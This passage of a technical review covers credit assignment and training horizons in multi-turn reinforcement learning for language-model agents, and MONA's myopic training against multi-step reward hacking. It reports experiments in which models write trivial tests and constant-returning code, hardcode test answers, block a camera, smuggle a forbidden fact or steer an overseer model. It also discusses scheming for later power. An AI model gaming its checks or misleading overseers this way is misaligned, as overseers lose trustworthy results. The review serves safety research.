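### Credit inside a turn

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning made up 85% to 97% of the tokens agents wrote in four environments. If every token in a turn gets the same credit, most of the update therefore goes to reasoning.

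Their method, ActFocus, lowers the weight on reasoning tokens and raises it on command tokens, especially those a frozen copy of the model is uncertain about. They had found that uncertainty about command tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same problem, while uncertainty about reasoning tokens had no detectable correlation. With PPO, ActFocus raised the final success rate on Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. For a model with half a billion parameters, success on Sudoku rose from 16.2% to 81.4%.

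ActFocus changes how strongly the credit affects each token's update, but not how PPO or GRPO computes that credit. Giving reasoning tokens less weight presumably also slows the learning of habits such as checking an answer. That may not matter much in these puzzles, where a whole attempt takes a few hundred tokens, but it could matter more in an agent that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning per turn.

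Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, a method from October 2026, combine credit for turns with credit for tokens. Their critic makes one kind of prediction before each response and another before each token. If $A_k^{\text{turn}}$ is the credit for response $k$ and $A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}$ is the credit for its token $j$, that token trains on

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\right)$$

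where the bar marks the average over the response and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a response has a turn credit of 0.6 and its four tokens have token credits of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens train on 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which still average 0.6. The token credits move credit around within the response but can't change how much the response gets.

VETTA uses a discount factor of 0.95 between turns and no discounting between tokens, so it has two horizons. A reward 20 turns later counts for 36% of its value in the response-level term, but the token-level corrections are not discounted, even across turns.

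Chen and colleagues compared it with several baselines, including a version of PPO that passes token credit across turns. The success rates below are for Sokoban, played from images, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks.

| Success rate (%) | GRPO | PPO, token credit across turns | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, sparse reward | 28.7 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, dense reward | 60.9 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
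| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

Most of the improvement came from assigning credit to turns instead of tokens, and adding the token corrections helped a little more. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 95.5% with VETTA and 94.3% with Turn-PPO. The paper's error bars come from sampling the same trained model three times, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

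A more informative ablation varied what the critic had learned while keeping the rule for assigning credit the same. On WebShop, training the model on turn credit alone gave 68.0% success if the critic had learned only turn values, but 59.8% if it had also learned token values. Training on token credit alone gave 44.8% if the critic had learned only token values and 67.4% if it had learned both. The critic's accuracy seems to matter at least as much as whether it predicts values for turns or tokens.

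FACTOR, which Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in August 2026 in *How Much, Then Where*, guarantees that the credits for an episode's actions add up to a fixed total. Here an action is only the command, without the reasoning before it. Its credit is

$$A_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$ and $V(x_t)$ is the predicted final reward just before it. The method sets the first $V$ to the average result for the task and the last one to zero. If a successful attempt earns 1, the average is 0.4 and the predictions in between are 0.7 and 0.6, the three actions get 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. These add up to 0.6, the amount by which the attempt beat the average.

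The credits add up to the right total even if the critic's predictions are wrong. Suppose the first action was a useful search, but the critic predicted 0.4 after it instead of 0.7. The credits would then be 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which still add up to 0.6, but the search would receive no credit. To improve the predictions, Ma and colleagues restore saved points in an episode and let the agent continue from them several times. This takes 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment and works only in environments that can restore a saved state. The resulting credits had the same sign as a more careful estimate 84% of the time.

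Within a command, FACTOR shifts credit toward tokens that are more probable once the environment's reply is in view. These shifts average out over the command. Reasoning tokens keep the shared credit for the whole episode, so the search command in the example might get 0.3 while the reasoning that led to it gets 0.6.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR reached 92.0% on ALFWorld, 82.4% on WebShop and 48.9% on ScienceWorld. GRPO reached 75.4%, 64.3% and 35.5%, and SERL, the method FACTOR builds on, reached 89.8%, 80.0% and 44.7%. Giving all actions equal credit lowered FACTOR's scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Shuffling the credits among the actions lowered its score by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld but didn't lower it on WebShop, so FACTOR's gain on WebShop can't have come from crediting the right action.

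| Method | What counts as the action | Tokens inside it | Discount between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as usual for agents | Token | All share the episode's credit | None |
| Turn-PPO | Response | All share the turn's credit | 0.99 |
| SeeUPO | Response | All share the turn's credit | None |
| VETTA | Response and token | Vary around the turn's credit | 0.95 for turn credit |
| FACTOR | Command | Vary around the command's credit | None |
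| ActFocus | Token | Commands weigh more than reasoning | As in PPO or GRPO |

All of these methods let a final reward reach the first turn, but only Turn-PPO and VETTA reduce it for earlier turns. The methods' results mostly concern noise, so we can't infer from them how changing the horizon itself affects an agent.

### Scoring the next reply or the rest of the conversation

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared the usual training on a chatbot's next reply with training on the rest of the conversation. To score a reply, they let the conversation continue for up to $w$ more turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user with a particular goal. They then rated the whole conversation on how well it met the goal, how interactive it was and how much text the user had to read and write. With $w = 0$, they applied the same kinds of rating to the reply alone, so only the horizon changed.

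On a document-editing task, looking ahead by one, two or three turns produced documents closer to the target than any of the three immediate rewards did. It also made conversations shorter and more interactive. Looking further ahead generally worked better, but Wu and colleagues recommend two turns because simulating more takes a lot of compute.

One of their examples closely resembles the choice between guessing and searching. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens with NLTK, a language-processing library. One reply writes the function at once and makes several assumptions, such as that everything should be converted to lowercase. The other asks which tokenizer the user wants. A judge rating helpfulness from the replies alone preferred the first. Both replies scored zero when the code was tested, because the function was wrong and the second reply had no code. The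 question scored far higher with a look-ahead of two or three turns.

The habit carried over to other tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on simulated coding conversations, then tested it on a question-answering benchmark. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. It seems to have picked up a general tendency to ask more, as well as some skill at knowing when to ask.

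In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The study compared it with the original model and a version prompted to ask questions. Neither was trained on immediate rewards, so the gains could have come from the longer horizon, the rest of the training, or both. The document-editing comparison is better evidence about the effect of the horizon, though it covers only one task and uses a simulated user.

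CollabLLM's single score for each reply already includes the effects of that reply on later turns, like the process rewards that depend on later success. Its horizon is therefore longer than it appears from the training code.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), calls credit assignment in direct preference optimization (DPO) "inherently myopic". DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other, and Li, Chen and colleagues argue that comparing two texts at one step can't account for what follows. That is true if the person or program choosing the preferred text considers only that step. But Wu and colleagues also trained with DPO, on pairs they had ranked by simulated future conversations, so the myopia comes from how one chooses the preferred text, not from DPO itself.

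### Varying the discount between turns

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) tests all three schemes on one task. Its model, also called Kevin, writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. After each turn, it receives feedback on whether the kernel was correct and how fast it ran, then tries again. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a correct kernel at half the standard speed scores 0.8.

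Baronio and colleagues settled on rewarding each turn with its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. When they used only the turn's own score, training failed to reward early turns that led to fast kernels later. Giving every turn the best score reached in the whole sequence ignored what each turn had contributed, and training needed more samples.

Suppose an agent's first kernel fails, its second runs at half the speed of the standard, and its third runs 1.5 times as fast as the standard, with scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.8. The first turn gets no reward if each turn is rewarded only for its own score. If later scores are added at a discount, the first turn gets 0.61 at γ = 0.4 and 1.79 at γ = 0.8, almost as much as the 1.8 for the third turn.

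They tested both discounts, and also tried using the largest discounted score instead of the sum. The model trained on the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although its first kernels were worse. With fewer turns, the model trained on the largest score with γ = 0.8 did better. The best horizon therefore depended on how they combined the scores and how many turns the model would have, and a longer one wasn't always better. They had limited computing power and couldn't vary much else, so their results don't support 0.4 as a general recommendation.

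A discount factor of γ = 0.4 wouldn't suit an agent that gets a reward only at the end, because a reward nine turns later has less than 0.03% of its value. Kevin can use such a low value because it receives a score every turn, and the kernel that benefits most from an attempt is often the next one. VETTA and Turn-PPO use 0.95 and 0.99, mostly on tasks where the main reward arrives last. We can't tell much about how far-sighted an agent is from its discount factor unless we also know when its rewards arrive.

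Baronio and colleagues also trained a version on single attempts, so there were no later turns to count. The table gives the speed of the fastest kernel relative to the standard, averaged over 100 new tasks, with 128 kernels per task in every case.

| How the 128 kernels were divided | Original model | Trained on single turns | Trained on several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 attempts of 1 turn | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
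| 32 attempts of 4 turns | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 16 attempts of 8 turns | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

The model trained on several turns does slightly worse than the single-turn model with one try and clearly better with eight. This is what one would expect from a longer horizon, which rewards trying something risky first and fixing it later. In single-turn training, a kernel one syntax error away from working scored 0, and Baronio and colleagues think this pushed the model toward safe, slow code. But multi-turn training also gives the model practice in reading error messages and timings, which could explain part of the gain. Both models solved 82% of tasks over eight turns.

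Few researchers have tested the shortest horizon in an agent for its own sake, because they expect it to hurt performance. The main exception is work that makes agents myopic for safety.

### Summaries and sub-agents

Long episodes exceed the context window, so part of the history has to be cut. Kevin's reasoning could reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns. Baronio and colleagues drop the reasoning from earlier turns and keep the kernels, the test results and a short summary that the model writes after each kernel.

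The model writes each turn's summary after finishing that turn's kernel, so the summary can't affect the kernel's score. If each turn got only its own reward, training would not favor useful summaries. In Kevin's scheme, the summary receives the turn's full credit, which includes 40% of the next turn's return, so training favors summaries that lead to a better kernel in the next turn.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) handles the same problem differently. It allows up to five rounds of refinement and also drops the earlier context, but a separate model, Qwen3-32B, summarizes what changed. The model in training receives this summary as outside text, like a tool's reply. Rewards from later turns could in principle still count toward its earlier code, but they can't train it to write better summaries, because Qwen3-32B writes them.

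Sub-agents raise the same issue on a larger scale. In the systems Li and colleagues survey, a planner breaks a question into parts, a coordinator hands them out, and executors search the web or run code. As of September 2025, training them all together wasn't yet practical. Most researchers trained only the planner, connected directly to a few basic tools, and expected to add the coordinator and executors later.

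A planner trained in this way can get credit for deciding to look something up, because the final reward covers everything it wrote. If it later delegates the search to an executor, the reward for the final report doesn't update the executor's weights. If the executor were trained separately, with a reward for each assignment, it would be far-sighted within the assignment but myopic about the report. For example, it might get the maximum reward for a thorough answer that is too long for the planner to use.

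Turns are also harder to count when one agent calls another. Suppose a planner writes five responses, and the second calls an executor that takes 40 turns. The final reward comes three turns after the call if only the planner's turns count, and 43 turns after it if the executor's turns count too. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the call gets 86% of the reward in the first case and 11% in the second.

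## Does cutting off later reward prevent multi-step reward hacking?

An agent trained with a long horizon can learn to search before it writes, but it can also learn to prepare a way of cheating. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well by doing something the designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return through several steps, at least two of which are needed together and aren't enough alone. For example, an agent might write weak tests in one response and bad code that passes them in the next.

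Developers usually patch reward hacks as they find them by changing the reward, which works only if somebody notices the hack. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for hacks that nobody notices. It stops rewarding the agent for the early steps that make these hacks possible, without trying to detect the hacks themselves.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

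If training counts only the reward for the current step, the agent has no reason to prepare a later hack, but it also has no reason to prepare anything useful. MONA therefore adds a second reward to each step:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right]$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, $r^A$, is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Neither term includes a reward from a later step.

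The agent could guess a file format, for an immediate score of 0.4, or search the documentation, for a score of 0. If an overseer expects the search to help and gives it an approval of 0.7 and the guess 0.2, the search has the higher total, 0.7 to 0.6. The agent learns to search because the overseer predicted that searching would help, without needing any reward from a later turn.

The overseer has to judge the action without observing what it led to, but the judgement can be arbitrarily elaborate. It could come from a hand-written rule, a model of human ratings, another language model applying written principles, or a whole research project. The agent can also explain its plan before the overseer scores it, although this gives the agent more chances to mislead the overseer within the step.

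The code change is small. Farquhar and colleagues collect complete episodes, split them into one-step episodes, add the approval if the reward doesn't already include it, and then run an ordinary policy-gradient update. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on single chatbot replies, which is myopic per response, is already close to this.

Scoring every step doesn't prevent multi-step reward hacking by itself, because if the scores are summed, an early step still gets credit for later scores that it helped inflate.

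### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows run from each decision or state to whatever it directly affects. Utility nodes represent the rewards that count toward the decision under study. An agent has a control incentive over a node if it could get more utility by setting that node directly. An earlier theorem shows that such an incentive requires a directed path from the decision, through the node, to a utility.

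Under ordinary training, every later reward counts toward action $a_i$. In the diagram, $a_i$ points to $s_i$, the state it immediately affects, and for every later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward up to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the only utilities for $a_i$ are $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and the only paths to them run through $s_i$. The action still affects later states, but those effects don't affect its utilities, so the agent has no control incentive over $s_{i+1}$ or anything beyond it.

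Under the theorem, the agent can still gain by making the overseer think too well of its current action, since $r_i^A$ is one of its utilities. But it can't gain by arranging for high approval at a later step.

The result also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to $r_i^A$. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving its approval, that arrow has to be added. This creates the path $a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow r_i^A$, and the incentive to control later states comes back. The theorem is also only about what training rewards, so it doesn't exclude a model that has picked up far-sighted goals some other way.

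### Writing tests and then passing them

The most detailed experiment has two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then reads the problem again, together with its own tests, and writes the code. Each response can be up to 4,096 tokens long. The 1,149 problems are an extended and cleaned-up version of a public set of basic Python exercises, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem also has ten to twenty reliable tests that the model never sees, which are used to calculate its true score.

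The first reward comes mainly from a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which checks each test. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The checker deliberately ignores coverage, so ten copies of one trivial test can get full marks. The second reward is the fraction of the model's own tests that its code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. (The first reward has a tenth of the weight of the second.)

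Both training methods use exactly these rewards. They differ only in whether the second reward also counts toward the first response. With some invented scores, the credit for the first response looks like this:

| Tests the model writes | First reward | Reward for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

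Ordinary training favors trivial tests because they are easier for the code to pass. MONA favors neither trivial nor thorough tests, since the checker scores them the same, so it doesn't push the model to make its tests less varied. The code in the second response then has to pass reasonably varied tests, which mostly means it has to be correct.

Over ten random seeds per method, ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, as one would expect since MONA doesn't maximize total reward. But MONA had the higher true score, with its code doing better on the hidden tests.

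The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 updates, both models wrote better code than at the start. On a problem that asked for the first and last letter of each word to be capitalized, the model under ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. By about 500 updates, the ordinary model was repeating one test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list from 1 to 5, which was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The ordinary model later settled into writing ten identical tests and returning a constant.

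The length penalty made this worse. Returning `A` instead of `sorted(A)` saves eight characters, which reduces the penalty by 0.016, and the output is still correct when the list is already sorted.

The setup is somewhat artificial. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues think this affected what the model explored. In early versions of the task, the model tried to cheat so rarely that it learned safe behavior under both methods. In the final version, it tried the hack during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. This result matters most because it shows that the model trained with MONA didn't avoid the hack simply because it had never tried it.

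In a second experiment, on loan applications, the model wasn't supposed to use a certain fact. Ordinary training taught it to pass that fact in disguised form from its first response to its second, but training with MONA didn't.

A third language-model experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher price limit in half of them. When training counted reward over the whole series, the agents could have benefited from taking turns to win at very low prices. They did find ways to signal whose turn it was during training, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but they didn't keep this up. They ended up bidding to their limits, just as they did when training counted one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to cooperate to the learning setup, which had two agents and much longer episodes.

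### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues also used a toy world, because two steps are too few to study how the horizon matters. The world is a four-by-four grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in one corner. A step here is a single move. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. The hack is to block the camera with a box, so that the episode continues, and then push both boxes in.

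An intended solution that takes 6 moves earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, while a hack that takes 16 earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. An agent that counts reward from the whole episode should therefore block the camera.

For the approval reward, they calculated how well an agent whose goal is to get only one box in the hole could expect to do from each position. They then varied the horizon from a single move to the whole episode. With accurate approval, the agent with a one-move horizon did what the designers wanted, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

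When random noise was added to the approval to imitate a worse overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. But even with a lot of noise, at some horizon it still did the task reliably without hacking. With the approval removed altogether, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

The safe horizon was longer when the hack was harder. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the further ahead it could look without cheating. A safe horizon is hard to choose in practice, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

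Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA works only by steering the agent away from discovering the hack. They started training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the right behavior from scratch. Since this agent already knew the hack, the change must have come from the incentives.

### Looking M steps ahead

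The horizons between one move and a whole episode use a rule called M-step myopia. Written so that $M = 1$ is MONA, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k \, r^I_{i+k} \; + \; r^A_{i+M-1} \right]$$

It counts the current environment reward and the next $M - 1$, drops all later ones, and relies on approval for everything after those $M$ steps. A discount factor instead reduces the weight of later rewards gradually.

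The window moves with the agent, so for $M > 1$ it doesn't divide an episode into separate units. White's discounts on transitions can't express this window. With $M = 2$, the second reward must count in full toward action 1 and the third toward action 2, so both transitions need a discount of 1. The product of these discounts is also 1, so the third reward counts in full toward action 1 as well, even though it falls outside that action's window.

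Rewards outside the window can still affect an action indirectly. Suppose again that $M = 2$. The agent takes the third reward into account when it chooses its second action. This may change the second reward, which counts toward the first action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be more benign than directly optimizing for the third reward, but they call it hard to predict.

A longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward, either. Their counterexample has one choice, between an upper and a lower path, each with three rewards. The following numbers behave as it requires:

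| Path | Rewards | Looking 1 step ahead | Looking 2 steps ahead | Looking 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends up with 91, the best possible total. An agent that looks two steps ahead prefers 9 to −9, so it takes the lower path and ends up with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the upper path again.

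The same kind of accident can happen with hacks. If the opening moves of a long hack also score well within $M$ steps, a myopic agent may make them and later find itself close enough to complete the hack. Myopia therefore can't rule out long hacks. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because an agent is unlikely to hit by chance on a long plan that looks good but turns out badly. That seems right for elaborate hacks, but less so for a hack that takes three steps.

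### What fits inside one step

A model can also cheat on the programming task in a single response. In the second step it can see the tests, so it can write a function that checks for each of the ten expected inputs and returns the matching answer. This code passes every test without solving the task. The reward comes at the end of the same response, so myopic training reinforces the code just as ordinary training does.

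Some of the models did write code like this. In the final version of the task, the length penalty outweighed the reward for doing so. Ten special cases of about 35 characters each incur a penalty of 0.70, while a one-line function of 45 characters incurs 0.09. So people had to notice the single-step hack and patch the task to deal with it. The same penalty strengthened the multi-step hack under ordinary training.

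How the task is split into responses also determines which hacks count as single-step. Suppose the model wrote the tests and the code together, in one response of up to 8,192 tokens, and got one combined reward at the end. The reward for the code would also reinforce the tests, so training with MONA would reward trivial tests too. The text, the checker and the cheating could all be the same as before, but the hack would now count as single-step, so MONA would not prevent it.

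MONA's safety case therefore depends on single-step hacks being easier to deal with. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to tamper with the evidence, less room to reach situations no human has seen, and less power to do damage. The argument assumes that each step is small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. That assumption is reasonable for a click or a short command but weaker for a response containing thousands of lines of code, and none of the experiments tests it.

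### Approval after the outcome is known

Judging an action in advance is hard, so it's tempting to let the overseer judge it afterward. AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued over this in 2020, years before Shah became the senior author of the work on MONA.

Ngo thought that myopic training gives up a lot for little benefit. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, sending it can earn a reward of 0 at first, and if the reply shows that it worked, a later reward will reinforce it. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email before the reply arrives, and so has to predict the reply.

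Shah answered that the overseer could let the episode finish, look at everything that happened, and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Training would still be myopic, because each action would get credit only for its own approval.

Ngo replied that this brings back the problem myopia was meant to solve. Suppose the agent takes ten actions that together mislead the overseer into thinking the final state is wonderful. An overseer who looks back over the episode will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them. Ordinary training would have the same effect by carrying one large final reward back through the episode, but here the overseer assigns the credit. Ngo called this arrangement "semi-myopia" and accepted that it makes feedback easier to give but leaves more room for manipulation.

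Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't wait N actions before judging. But he thought many reward failures don't involve manipulation. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, and a person asked to approve each action would have objected to the circling.

Later evidence favors Ngo on manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen model completed the task after the agent's first response, and they used the result as the approval for that response. The agent was still myopic, and it couldn't coordinate with its own later actions because the frozen model took them. It learned to cheat anyway, by writing a first response that steered the frozen model toward the forbidden information. Approval based on what the agent itself did next would presumably be at least as easy to exploit.

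MONA accordingly rules out Shah's earlier suggestion. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing an approval reward, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Rejects good plans that it couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | May overrate an action that sounds good |
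| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task itself and looks at the result | The agent can nudge it into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Excludes only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Identical to ordinary training |

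They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. Shah has since recommended a small exception for agents that use a computer. If the agent clicks on a link, the overseer should see the page that opens, because this prevents silly mistakes and seems safe. This is consistent with the causal diagram, in which the agent already has an incentive to control the state immediately after its action.

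Ngo raised another objection that applies even to an overseer that only predicts. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If it does so accurately enough to tell whether the book will sell, the propaganda may persuade the overseer. If it can't predict that much detail, it also can't supervise work in which small details matter, such as building a rocket, where it would have to approve particular nuts and bolts months before anyone used them.

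Shah answered that the overseer should be more capable than the agent, for instance because it can call on many AI assistants and take its time. He also doubted that people judge actions mainly by forecasting results. The experiments can't settle this part of the dispute because their language-model overseers don't forecast results at all. One checks whether tests are correct, and the other looks for a forbidden topic.

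The two also disagreed about whether myopic training is really a different kind of training. Ngo pointed out that any approval function can be turned into a reward for ordinary training:

$$R(s, a, s') = r^A(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} r^A(s', a')$$

The reward for an action is its approval minus the discounted approval of the best action in the next state. When the agent adds up these rewards along its best course of action, the intermediate approvals cancel, so it prefers the same actions as the myopic agent. Ngo concluded that any safety must come from the content of the feedback, since a far-sighted agent could learn the same behavior.

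Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to use it, because the agent would have to repeat the credit assignment the overseer had already done. His main concern was that a small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan the best one available, whereas a small error in approval rarely does, because the overseer would also have to approve of the steps that lead to the disaster.

Ngo noted that his equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its own feedback. The programming task breaks that condition, since the model writes the tests that later determine its reward. The two kinds of training produced different results on this task, so the experiment shows a benefit of myopia in a case his argument didn't cover.

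### The cost in capability

MONA rules out good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose an overseer expects action A to lead to a result worth 0.6 and action B to one worth 0.5, but B actually leads to a measured result of 0.9 through a series of moves the overseer wouldn't have thought of. An agent given ordinary training can learn to choose B, while an agent trained with MONA chooses A. Choosing A gives up 0.3 if the 0.9 is real, but avoids a hack if the 0.9 comes from a blocked camera. The training procedure has no way to distinguish these cases, and by assumption the overseer can't either.

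Farquhar and colleagues use the Go program AlphaGo as an example of the first case. Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so MONA would have had trouble learning it.

The MONA paper proves that an agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the result an expert could expect to achieve after it. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest approval then does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it improves on the expert's choice at each step and loses nothing afterwards. If the approval comes from a perfect expert, the agent is perfect too. Imitating the expert would give no improvement. These results assume that the approvals are exactly right and that training finds the best policy.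 They show what is possible, but don't establish how much capability is lost by using MONA on real tasks.

Nobody has measured the resulting loss of performance on long tasks with language models. Shah thinks the agent would more likely be inefficient than good at pleasing its overseer and useless at everything else. If the overseer wrongly approves of a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve of going back on the next step, and probably won't make the same mistake twice in a row. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems more capable than current ones, and for special cases in which even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They don't otherwise recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can still find and patch most of those systems' hacks.

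*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) is a follow-up that looked at what happens when the approval comes from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. Heath first went through the data released with the camera experiment. Agents with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and exact approval never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm the reported contrast but don't replicate it.

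Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action was part of the intended behavior and one to predict whether it was part of a hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

That is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to cheat. Training was also very short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the classifiers. The result does show that MONA's near-perfect score in the grid depends on near-perfect approval, which no real overseer can give.

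### Approving single reasoning steps

In all of these language-model experiments, a step was at least one whole response. Reasoning models can plan a good deal within a response, so a commenter in an online discussion of MONA suggested treating each reasoning step as an action that needs approval.

In this proposal, a human rater reads a problem, its intended solution and a partial reasoning trace, and chooses the better of two possible next steps. The rater should value both progress and clarity. Several small steps should score higher than a correct leap to the same conclusion that the rater can't follow. For long traces, two AI debaters argue about which step is better. One might point out, for example, that an impressive step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. A judge model learns to imitate the rater's decisions, and its scores become the approval reward.

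Per-step approval could support habits that other short-sighted training does not encourage, such as writing "wait" and checking an answer, because a judge who knows that checking helps can approve of it immediately. Deng and colleagues used a related method that rewarded each step for resembling an expert's. Approval allows more freedom because the judge can prefer a model's step to anything the judge would have written.

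Judging each step also takes far more judgements: 200 for a trace of 200 steps, where an outcome reward needs one. In mathematics this looks like a poor trade, because a correct final answer is often easy to verify and the value of a half-finished idea is not. It looks better for work such as fiction, where nobody can check the final result automatically but people can often say which of two ideas they prefer.

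Another suggestion is to let the model do some of its reasoning out of the judge's view. Before each step, the model thinks privately about how to win approval, then writes the step that the judge will see. A separate monitor reads the private thoughts for signs that the model intends to mislead the judge. Training still credits those thoughts with the approval that the step earns, so it is again far-sighted over the reasoning within each step, and the monitor has to catch any hacks that fit within that reasoning.

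## Can a model care about what happens after its episode?

MONA shortens the horizon to less than an episode. Most agent training leaves it at the full episode, which is short enough for the argument about the robot on its three-by-three grid, since a robot that counts only the current episode has no reason to pretend. That argument makes two independent assumptions. The first is that training responds only to what happens within the episode its designers have in mind. The second is that a model trained this way ends up with goals that also stop at the end of that episode.

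### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Its length depends on what the weight updates respond to, not on what the designers call an episode.

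The incentivized episode can't be longer than training itself. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action. The incentivized episode is usually far shorter, and it often matches the intuitive one because designers tend to pick units that end with a reward and a reset. But a poor choice of unit can mislead them. Someone who called each next-token prediction an episode would be wrong to conclude that pretraining never shapes a computation to help predict later tokens.

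Carlsmith's test case is an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Always giving earns an average of 10 a day, compared with 1 for always taking. If training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

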